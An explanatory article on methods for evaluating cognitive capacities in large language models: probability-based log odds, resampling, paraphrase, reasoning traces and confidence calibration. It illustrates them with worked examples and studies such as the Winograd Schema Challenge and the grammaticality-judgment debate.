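# Evaluating thought in large language models with confidence measures, reasoning traces, resampling and paraphrase

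## What does a pass or a fail on a cognitive test leave out?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing which small pieces of text tend to follow which, then produces text one piece at a time. Researchers give such a model a cognitive test, a set of questions or scenarios often borrowed from psychology, to find out whether it has some ability, such as inferring what another person believes, completing an analogy, or matching a verb to its subject. Each question or scenario is called an item, and the ability the test is meant to measure is called the capacity. Researchers mostly mark each item right or wrong and report the share the model got right.

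The share of test items a model gets right measures its performance, meaning how well the model does on a given occasion and under given constraints. Researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about its competence, the capacity underlying that performance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of the steps in between. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics has to choose a task that stands in for it, such as multiplying three-digit integers, write a thousand problems, and pick a way to score them. Accuracy counts an answer that is off by one and an answer that is off by half a million as the same failure. Mean error, which the researcher can compute from the same outputs, reflects how far off the answers are.

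Four methods recover some of the information lost when an answer is marked only right or wrong. A researcher can measure how confident the model is in its answer, read the intermediate text it writes before answering (its reasoning trace, or chain of thought), run the same prompt many times and record the spread of answers (resampling), or reword the item without changing its meaning or correct answer (paraphrase). All four depend on how a model arrives at an answer.

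### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user can sometimes set. At T = 1 the formula returns the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature gives the most probable token a larger share, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer ends. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token every time. Practitioners often call this temperature 0, because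 the formula approaches greedy decoding as T approaches 0.

The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so researchers generally add the logarithms of those probabilities instead. Subtracting the rival answer's log probability from this sum gives the log odds, a graded score that is zero when the two answers are equally probable.

A model's score also depends on how it was trained. A base model has learned only to continue text, so a researcher has to write the item as an unfinished passage and see how the model continues it. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further, on requests paired with good responses and often on human ratings, until it answers questions. A reasoning model is trained further still, largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, and it writes a long trace before its answer. The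 three kinds of model can score differently on the same item, and a published score means little unless the model and settings are reported with it.

### Two models that both pass

An invented test item reads, "Dana is older than Ruth, and Ruth is older than Maya. Of Dana and Maya, the older one is", and the correct next word is "Dana". Suppose each name is a single token. One hypothetical model, A, gives "Dana" a probability of 0.55 and "Maya" 0.45, while another, B, gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Under greedy decoding, both models print "Dana" and pass.

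A researcher with access to the probabilities can tell the two models apart with one query to each. The log odds of the right answer are ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.20, for Model A and ln(0.99/0.01), about 4.60, for Model B. Asking each model how sure it is might also separate them, but stated confidence is itself generated text and may not match the probabilities.

Resampling estimates the same quantity from the model's outputs alone. In 100 runs at temperature 1, Model A should be right about 55 times and Model B about 99 times. If the researcher requires five right answers out of five, Model A passes about 5% of the time and Model B about 95%. Resampling needs many runs when the probability of a right answer is near 50%. For Model A, it takes nearly 400 runs before a 95% confidence interval around 55% excludes 50%. The result also depends on the temperature. At temperature 2 the two models'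 probabilities fall to about 0.53 and 0.91, at 0.5 they rise to 0.60 and very nearly 1, and at 0 both models answer "Dana" on every run, small numerical noise aside.

If the item is reworded and the new wording happens to push the log odds half a unit towards "Maya" in both models, Model A's probability for "Dana" drops to 0.43 and it fails, while Model B's drops to 0.98 and it passes. Here paraphrase seems to measure confidence only indirectly, but it can also show that the confidence has a bad source. If Model B has learned in training to name whoever the text mentions first, it will give "Dana" 0.99 on the original wording, and it will give the wrong name an equally high probability when a paraphrase begins "Maya is younger than Ruth". This Model B would rate highly on both log odds and resampling, but the rewording would expose the problem. An altered item, a version changed so that the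 correct answer is different, would also expose it if Dana were the youngest of the three but still mentioned first.

A reasoning trace may or may not distinguish the two models. Model A's trace might show confusion about what "older" implies while Model B's reasons clearly from Dana to Ruth to Maya, or both might show the same clear reasoning. Once the text ends in "so Dana is older than Maya", almost any model will put nearly all its probability on "Dana", and the gap between 0.55 and 0.99 disappears. A trace also may not reflect what the model relied on to reach its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful when it does.

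### A misleading pass: the Winograd Schema Challenge

Both passes and failures on real tests have misled researchers. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2012 as a test of common sense, contains sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large". The model has to say what "it" refers to. Each sentence has a twin in which a one-word change gives a different answer. In this example, replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models* (Ivanova, 2023) reports that models were scoring above 90% by 2020.

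In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the test with the necessary information removed. They further trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, on Winogrande, a collection of about 40,000 similar sentences. They then cut each test item down to the half that contains the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", from which no reader could tell what was too large. The model still chose the right noun 64.88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the full sentences it scored 89.71%. When they gave credit only if the model got both twins right, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%, the full-sentence score fell to 79.41% and the half-sentence score to 33.88%.

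Leftover cues like these explain only part of the model's success. It scores 15 points above guessing when given half the sentence and 40 points above when given all of it. On the items that earlier annotators had judged free of simple word associations, the half-sentence score on pairs was exactly at chance, while the full-sentence score barely changed. The results were more damaging when Elazar and colleagues left out the extra training. They rewrote the items so that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT models could fill in a missing word without having been trained on Winogrande, and every model scored at chance on pairs. They infer that much of the apparent common sense came from training on Winogrande rather than from earlier training on general text. A confidence measure would probably have missed this, since a strong word association also produces a high probability.

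Those models are now outdated, and the challenge can no longer settle the question for newer ones, because its items are freely available online and may have been in their training data. On other tests, though, later models have also given right answers without the right reasons. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell's essay on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models. Her group gave them puzzles about grids of coloured squares, which the models received as numbers, and asked for both the solution and the underlying rule. When the models' solution was correct, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

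### A misleading fail: nested agreement

In English, one clause can sit inside another, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red." A speaker has to match "holds" to "man" and "are" to "keys", even when other nouns come between them. Linguists are interested in such sentences because they involve recursion, or applying a rule to its own output, which many regard as central to human language.

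*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI base model from 2019, on sentences of this type. The test was whether the right verb form got a higher probability than the wrong one. Without the words "near the cabinet", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. With those words, they scored below chance in one condition, where a singular noun stands between two plural ones ("the keys that the man near the cabinets..."). People had stayed above chance on such constructions in an earlier experiment in Italian.

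A bare "fail" leaves out both the size and the direction of the error. A model with no grasp of the construction should get about half the items right, so a score below that means the model is consistently biased towards the wrong form. Lakretz and colleagues found a bias towards plural verbs in every model they tested.

The comparison with people was uneven, however. Ivanova recounts how Andrew Lampinen re-examined it in 2022. The human participants had received instructions, 40 practice trials, and feedback after every response, while the models had received only the sentences. Lampinen tested another model, Chinchilla, both without a prompt and with one containing example sentences of similar structure. With the examples, it improved drastically and outperformed people. The change of model cannot explain this improvement, because he tested Chinchilla both ways, but the result does not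 show that GPT-2 would also have improved. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly concludes that models of this type handle nested agreement as well as people do when given a few examples.

On this account, the bare sentences imposed an auxiliary demand, something an item requires besides the capacity under test. They required the model to pick up an unusual sentence pattern without examples. The examples may have taught Chinchilla the construction rather than revealed an ability it already had, but the practice trials may equally have taught it to the people. Lampinen suspects that they did, and argues that participants began at chance and only gradually improved. Ivanova treats this last claim as speculative, but her recommendation does not depend on it. She holds that if people get practice and feedback, a model compared with them should get the chance to learn too. Researchers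 still disagree about which conditions make a comparison fair.

### Advice from the study of infants and animals

Psychologists faced these problems long before language models existed, because they also study minds that cannot explain themselves. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, proposes that researchers use the methods of developmental psychology to find out what abstractions support a model's behaviour. Mitchell extends the idea to the study of animals, using the example of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst removed the suspected cue and found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer, or if the horse could not see the questioner's face. Elazar and colleagues instead removed the information that the tested capacity needs, and part of the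 success remained.

Ivanova's preprint lists ten do's and don'ts, and her 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* discusses 14 methodological considerations, according to Georgia Tech, her university. She recommends control conditions that expose shortcuts, human data on the same items, and more than one test of each capacity, because success on twenty varied tests of reasoning about other minds is harder to attribute to luck than success on one. She also warns that if a researcher changes "trophy" to "prize" in a famous item, a model may still get it right by association. A correct answer to a light paraphrase is therefore weak evidence that the model is applying a general principle.

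Mitchell complains that almost all benchmark studies measure only accuracy. They do not test whether a model gives the same answer when the prompt is repeated, which resampling would show, or whether it can handle variations that would not affect a person's answer, which paraphrasing would test. They also rarely examine how the model solved the task. A reasoning trace may provide evidence of this, if a researcher can obtain one.

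### What commercial models let a researcher see

Researchers often cannot set the temperature of the leading commercial models, and they cannot always get the probabilities. According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, as of November 2026, developers must remove the temperature and log-probability settings from any request in which the reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", so researchers can still use those settings if the model does no reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept it. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) gives the same restriction for GPT-6 Astra. Its entry for GPT-6.2, released on November 17, does not mention these settings and refers developers to a separate migration guide. The restriction is older than GPT-6. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed both settings as unsupported on the reasoning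 models of mid-2025.

Anthropic's strongest public model is no more open. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature, and its list of baseline settings has no entry for log probabilities. Both models always have reasoning switched on. They also reject a prefilled answer, an opening the researcher writes for the model. In the invented item above, a prefill of "The older one is" would make the next token a choice between Dana and Maya, which is the cleanest place to take a measurement.

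Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, which the newer Claude models leave out by default. Several of these newer models may refuse if asked to write out their reasoning in the answer. Google also offers summaries for its Gemini models, which it describes as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". It does not let developers turn thinking off on Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have more access to an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which the documentation of LangChain4j, an open-source programming library, lists temperature and log-probability settings.

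To tell Model A from Model B through an interface like that of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, a researcher would have to run the item many times at the temperature the provider has fixed, reword it, or ask for a stated confidence. Each run may also include a new hidden trace, so answers can vary because of the reasoning as well as the choice of the final word. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give researchers access to the probabilities, the temperature and the full trace. They also stay the same, whereas a company can change a closed model without notice. Ivanova therefore wants basic research on cognitive capacities to favour open models. She accepts tests of closed models for practical questions about what they can safely do, but warns that the results might not replicate.

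## How can a model's probabilities be read as graded confidence?

A researcher can compute an open-weight model's log odds of the right answer over its rival with a few lines of code, but several choices in the method can change the result.

### From probabilities to log odds

The researcher first fixes the candidate answers. For the invented item about Dana, Ruth and Maya they are "Dana" and "Maya". In a grammar test they may be two whole sentences, and in a multiple-choice test they may be single letters. The researcher then gives the model the prompt followed by each candidate in turn, and reads off the log probability of every token in the candidate, given all the text before it. The sum is the log probability of the candidate:

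log P(answer | prompt) = Σ_k log p(token_k | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

log odds = log P(right answer | prompt) − log P(wrong answer | prompt)

Model A's log odds of 0.20 are its log probability for "Dana" (−0.60) minus its log probability for "Maya" (−0.80). Model B's log odds of 4.60 are −0.01 minus −4.61. Each additional unit of log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the odds of "Dana" over "Maya" are 1.2 to 1 for Model A and 99 to 1 for Model B.

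Log odds compare only the two candidates. A model that gave "Dana" 0.0055 and "Maya" 0.0045 would also score 0.20, although 99% of its probability lay on other continuations. The candidates' total probability is worth reporting too, because a low total suggests that the prompt did not lead the model towards either answer.

Summing log probabilities over tokens tends to favor short answers, because each further token can only lower the sum. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, used the sum when the answers were sets of digits, but took the mean when they were prices such as "$10.00" and "$1.50". However, once a model has produced the first half of a long name, the remaining tokens are nearly certain, which raises the mean.

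Tokens also do not always end where words end. Suppose the right answer is "Dan", and the model's vocabulary splits "Dana" into "Dan" and "a". The probability of the token "Dan" then covers both names. To get the probability of the name "Dan" alone, the researcher multiplies the token's probability by the probability that the next token starts a new word or is a punctuation mark. If the token "Dan" has a probability of 0.60 and the model then gives a total of 0.25 to tokens that continue the word, the name "Dan" has a probability of 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45.

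One answer may have several wordings, which split the probability between them. If a model gives "sofa" 0.30, "couch" 0.25 and "chair" 0.35, the log odds of "sofa" against "chair" are −0.15. A researcher who counts "couch" as the same answer as "sofa" adds their probabilities before taking the logarithm, and the log odds become 0.45.

Finally, a model may favour one candidate regardless of the question, perhaps because the word is common. Swapping the names in the item helps to detect this. If Model A's score of 0.20 combines 0.30 from a preference for the name "Dana" with −0.10 from the item's content, it will score −0.40 on the swapped version, where "Maya" is the right answer. The two scores average −0.10, so Model A passed the original version because of its preference for the name.

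### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A researcher could also ask the model which answer is right. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether this gives the same result as measuring the model's probabilities directly. The direct method might compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The alternative puts the same words in a question, such as which word is most likely to come next. They call this a metalinguistic prompt because it asks for a judgment about language.

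They tried one direct measurement and three styles of prompt on six models, three sizes of Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. There were four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence, with 384 simple factual sentences and 222 items from news articles of March 2023
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, with 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview"
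- judging whether a single sentence is good English
- choosing the better of two sentences, with the same 735 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as in the single-sentence task

The direct method nearly always performed best, though the smallest Flan-T5, for example, predicted last words best when given an instruction. The two methods generally agreed less as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Every model that scored above chance when asked did better when shown both sentences together. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such a prompt does not prove that a model lacks the grammatical generalisation.

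In Hu and Levy's smaller trial in Mandarin Chinese, prompting was more accurate than direct measurement on one task. GPT-3.5 had to choose between two sentences, and the prompts were right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for direct measurement. They suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English, scored Chinese sentences badly without context, and that the Chinese text of the prompt supplied some. Direct measurement can evidently place auxiliary demands on a model too.

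Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, made a similar comparison for knowledge of everyday events. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A model passed an item if it gave the plausible sentence a higher probability than the implausible one. The table shows the share of items passed.

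| Implausible sentence | People | Mistral, base / tuned | Falcon, base / tuned | MPT, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: "The laptop bought the teacher" | 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Unlikely, roles swapped: "The boy tutored the nanny" | 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Unlikely, object changed: "The actor won the battle" | 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.93 |

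Falcon and MPT performed at chance on every prompt that asked about plausibility directly. Mistral's results depended on the wording. On sentence pairs with swapped roles, its tuned version scored 0.84 when asked which of two numbered sentences was more plausible, compared with 0.73 from its probabilities. When the prompt defined plausibility at length and asked for a yes or no, it scored 0.50. A good prompt can therefore beat the probabilities, but a researcher who tried only one prompt could have reached very different conclusions about Mistral depending on which prompt they chose.

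Instruction tuning mostly left these scores unchanged or lowered them slightly. Mistral's score on the swapped roles dropped the most, and much of the difference between base and tuned models came from sentences in the active voice. A tuned model's probabilities may therefore not carry the same information as its base model's.

In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues found that the probability of a key word reflected context more consistently than the probability of the whole sentence. "The girl had a little beak" is odd on its own, but reasonable after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". The six models gave "beak" a higher probability after that sentence than after an unhelpful one on 90% to 99% of items. For the whole target sentence, the figure was only 76% to 84%. Once "beak" had appeared, the models gave the remaining words about the same probability in either context,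 which diluted the difference.

### Why small models lose more when asked

If a question adds demands beyond the ability it tests, they should lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's, much as a young child may fail a task by misunderstanding the instructions. Hu and Frank tested this on 13 open base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared direct probabilities with metalinguistic prompts. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared the answer the model wrote with whichever listed answer it gave the highest probability. A model can give the right answer more probability than the listed rivals and still write something else.

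They called the difference between the two methods' scores the "demand gap". For word prediction, they measured it in the log probability of the right word. For the other three tasks, they used log odds computed from each model's accuracy, as ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), instead of from its probabilities on single items. Larger models had smaller gaps in analogical reasoning (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, more marginally, grammaticality (p = 0.046). The researchers also tested OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction at ten stages of its training. On both tasks, the less demanding method revealed the ability earlier.

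The exception was a set of trick questions. For example, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive answer for the coat is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. On these questions, the gap did not depend significantly on model size, and larger models generally did no better because they strongly favoured the intuitive answer. Comparing probabilities can therefore reveal a model's preference for a particular wrong answer.

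Hu and Frank's models had no instruction tuning, and all date from early 2024 or earlier. Modern tuned models are trained far more on answering questions, so asking them directly probably lowers their scores less on simple items, though we can't tell from this study how much less.

### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

Two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same 80 sentences because one asked models for judgments and the other measured their probabilities. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, whether each sentence was grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, half of them contained an error, and each model saw every sentence ten times. Mean accuracy was 57%. The models answered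 "yes" 75% of the time, and text-davinci-003 answered "yes" 89% of the time, so it was nearly perfect on correct sentences and very poor on incorrect ones. The models also changed their answers when a sentence was repeated. Eighty native speakers did much better, and Dentella and colleagues argued that such models were not ready to serve as theories of human language.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question also tests whether a model can apply the phrase "grammatically correct". They wrote a partner for each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue (a minimal pair) and checked which of the two had the higher probability. The two davinci models scored at or near the maximum on everything except centre embedding, the nesting of clauses inside one another, where people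 scored only 47%. The more a sentence's probability exceeded its partner's, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of about 0.7. *Language Models as Models of Language* takes this as evidence that graded preferences can reflect graded linguistic knowledge.

The reply also objected that people had pressed one of two keys while the models answered freely. When the models were given the exact instructions people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both davinci models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outperformed people. The sentences were online by then, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

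In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) answered that this held people and models to different standards, because people had judged sentences one at a time, not in pairs. If probability tracks grammaticality, they argue, some cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cut-off they found classified 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as when the models were asked to judge the sentences.

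Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why both results can hold. In their account a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message m, and on whether the sentence expresses it grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

P(sentence) = Σ over m and g of P(sentence | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Suppose errors are rare, with probability ε. For a minimal pair with the same message, the formula then reduces approximately to:

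log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

When two sentences have the same message and differ only in grammar, subtracting one's log probability from the other's removes the effect of the message and leaves the effect of the error. If the messages differ, their effects don't cancel and can easily outweigh the effect of the grammar. For example, GPT-2 gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", since people seldom write about several moons.

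They tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair were correlated, as they should be if the message largely determines both. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a much larger open model from 2024, gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of English pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

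That ceiling held even after corrections for length and word frequency. One of the two best corrections, the syntactic log-odds ratio, subtracts each word's general log probability from its log probability in context, then averages over the N tokens:

SLOR = (1/N) Σ_n [log p(w_n | earlier words) − log p(w_n)]

The mean log probability, which corrects only for length, also did relatively well.

This defends minimal pairs but concedes part of the objection, because we can't judge whether a sentence is grammatical from its probability alone. Dentella and colleagues showed that three models judged sentences badly when asked, and the davinci models' results with the human instructions support this. Their opponents showed that those models still favoured grammatical forms over close alternatives. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether that preference counts as competence.

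### What probabilities add to accuracy

CognitivEval, a set of testing tools, records both a model's answer and the probability the model assigned to it. de Langis, Park and colleagues used it to run classic psychology experiments in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 30 versions of every prompt.

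In the flanker task, a person sees a row of letters and responds only to the middle one. The instructions might be to press A for X or C, and L for B or V. All the letters in "XXCXX" map to the same key, while the outer letters in "BBCBB" map to the wrong one. The models were nearly perfect on matching rows but only 40% to 60% accurate on conflicting rows, where people reach about 93% to 96%. Even when a model answered a conflicting row correctly, it tended to give the right answer a lower probability than it did on matching rows.

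The lower probability on conflicting rows may be comparable to people's slower responses to them. But with two possible answers and accuracy near 50%, many of the correct answers may instead have been only slightly more probable than the wrong ones, and another wording would have reversed them. In either case, an accuracy table would count these answers the same as those given with high probability. De Langis and colleagues add that the models may have trouble with the idea of a centre, in which case the task would not be measuring attention.

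The backward digit span task asks for a list of digits in reverse order. As the answer is many tokens long, de Langis and colleagues used perplexity, which turns the average log probability of the N tokens into a positive number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_k log p(token_k))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every correct token, and higher values mean it was less certain. Qwen2-7B was equally accurate on lists of 15, 20 and 30 digits, but its perplexity on the correct answer was higher for 30 digits, which shows that the longest lists were harder for it.

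### Do abilities appear suddenly?

All-or-nothing scoring of long answers can also hide gradual improvement. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a list of 15 digits entirely right with probability p^15. Raising p from 0.60 to 0.80 moves accuracy on whole lists from almost zero to 4%. A slightly smaller rise, from 0.80 to 0.98, moves it from 4% to 74%. On a graph of accuracy against model size, the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

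Researchers had reported many such jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ability is "emergent" in this sense when models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the improvement was mostly smooth when they replotted results with continuous measures, though they allowed that some real discontinuities might exist.

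Items with one-word answers can produce the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score z that rises steadily with scale s, as z = a log s + b, while the test shows only whether z exceeds a threshold. With greedy decoding and two candidate answers, the score is the log odds of the correct answer and the threshold is zero. Four models with log odds of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 improve in equal steps, but the first two fail the item and the last two pass.

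Some jumps remain even with continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They plotted test results against pre-training loss, the average negative log probability a model gives to the next token of ordinary text, which falls as the model improves. On MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of exam questions in English and Chinese, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct choice, a continuous score, also stayed flat until about that point, so the jump is hard to attribute to the scoring.

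A third measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Du and colleagues reply that a falling Brier score need not mean progress on the task. For example, if a model has no information about which of four options is right, it averages 1.5 by putting all its probability on a random option, but scores 0.75 by giving each option 25%.

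Later work has added to both sides. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script still show discontinuities. It also criticises the cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used to define a jump, because scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four increasingly large models would not qualify. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports abrupt changes in small models on several continuous measures at once. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the issue also depends on what a score means for mastery of the task. A calculator that gets most digits right is still useless, so a sudden rise in fully correct answers can matter to users even if the underlying probabilities rose smoothly.

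Schaeffer and colleagues are right to warn that a jump in accuracy alone cannot establish a jump in capacity, but the results of Du and colleagues show that their argument does not explain every case. Hu and Frank add that the model size at which an ability first appears also depends on how demanding the test is.

### When the model reasons first

All these measurements rely on the model answering straight away. De Langis and colleagues left out reasoning models because their method needs probabilities at set points in the response, and because the human versions of their tasks leave little time for deliberate thought. With a reasoning model, a researcher has to read the probability either before or after the reasoning trace, and neither option is satisfactory.

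Probabilities measured before the reasoning trace show what the model would answer without reasoning. A model with log odds of 0.20 at that point might reach the right answer every time after reasoning, or it might reason its way to a wrong one. OpenAI's recent models return log probabilities only with reasoning switched off, so they allow only this measurement. After the trace, the probability is close to 1 for whatever answer the text has reached, right or wrong.

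The quantity that corresponds to the model's final answer is an average over the traces t it might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ_t P(t | question) · P(answer | question, t)

There are far too many possible traces to add up, but a researcher can estimate the average by sampling some. If 14 of 20 traces end with "Dana" and six with "Maya", each with a probability near 1, the estimate for "Dana" is about 0.70 and the log odds are about 0.85. The token probabilities then add almost no information to a count of the 20 answers.

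## Does it help to ask a model how sure it is?

Researchers can ask any model that answers in text how sure it is, but before relying on the replies, they have to compare them with which answers the model got right and wrong.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked models for a score from 0 to 100. Other researchers ask for a percentage, or for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can instead show it the question and its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability it gives to "true". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls this measure P(True).

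Researchers can also infer confidence from a model's behaviour. They can ask the model to think again and see whether it keeps its answer, on the assumption that a confident model will. Or they can let it decline items or pass them to a teammate, and see which ones it gives up.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and the proportion of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about 80 of them should be right. Average confidence minus accuracy gives a model's overconfidence, but too much confidence on some items can cancel out too little on others. Researchers therefore sort the N answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin. With n_m answers in bin m, the expected calibration error is:

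ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

The Brier score, which Du and colleagues computed over all the options, needs no bins. For the chosen answer alone, it compares each confidence s_i with the outcome c_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (s_i − c_i)²

Confidence can also be judged on discrimination, which is whether it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

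Suppose two models each get seven out of ten items right. Model C reports 70% confidence in every answer, while Model D reports 90% in its right answers and 10% in its wrong ones.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the seven right answers | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence on the three wrong answers | 70% | 10% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

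Model C is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same 70% confidence, so a researcher can't use that confidence to identify the three wrong answers. The researcher could have got the same 70% from the model's score on a similar test. Model D has a larger calibration error, but its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. That error is easy to correct by reading 90% as 100% and 10% as 0%, while no rescaling would separate Model C's right answers from its wrong ones.

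### From base models to chat models

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic's base models of the time, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and calibration.

P(True) was harder for the models. Without examples in the prompt, it was usually close to 50%. Examples helped, mainly by improving calibration rather than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially on questions with short answers.

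They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly, a measure they called P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.61 on supplying the last word of a passage and 0.62 on school maths problems. When the training covered four kinds of task, including the passages but not the maths problems, its AUROC rose to 0.85 on the passages and 0.75 on the maths problems.

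These results are dated, and the chat models that most people now use are less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on the MMLU exam questions. Calibration error, measured from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters, rose from 0.04 in the base version of Qwen3 30B to 0.14 in the tuned version with its chat format. For Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

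Asking the models directly how sure they were did not fix their calibration. P(True) had a lower calibration error than a stated percentage in every version of all six models, but for the tuned Qwen3 30B in chat format the error was still 0.19 with P(True) and 0.68 with a stated percentage. The errors are this large partly because the researchers asked about all four options of each question, three of which were wrong, and the models were overconfident about many of the wrong ones.

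Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then presented identical answers as either the model's own or the user's. The models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points on P(True), 18 on stated percentages and 27 on the verbal scale. A researcher can therefore reduce overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's. Kadavath and colleagues had pointed out that their models had no explicit way to identify who wrote a piece of text, whereas a chat format labels each message as the user's or the model's.

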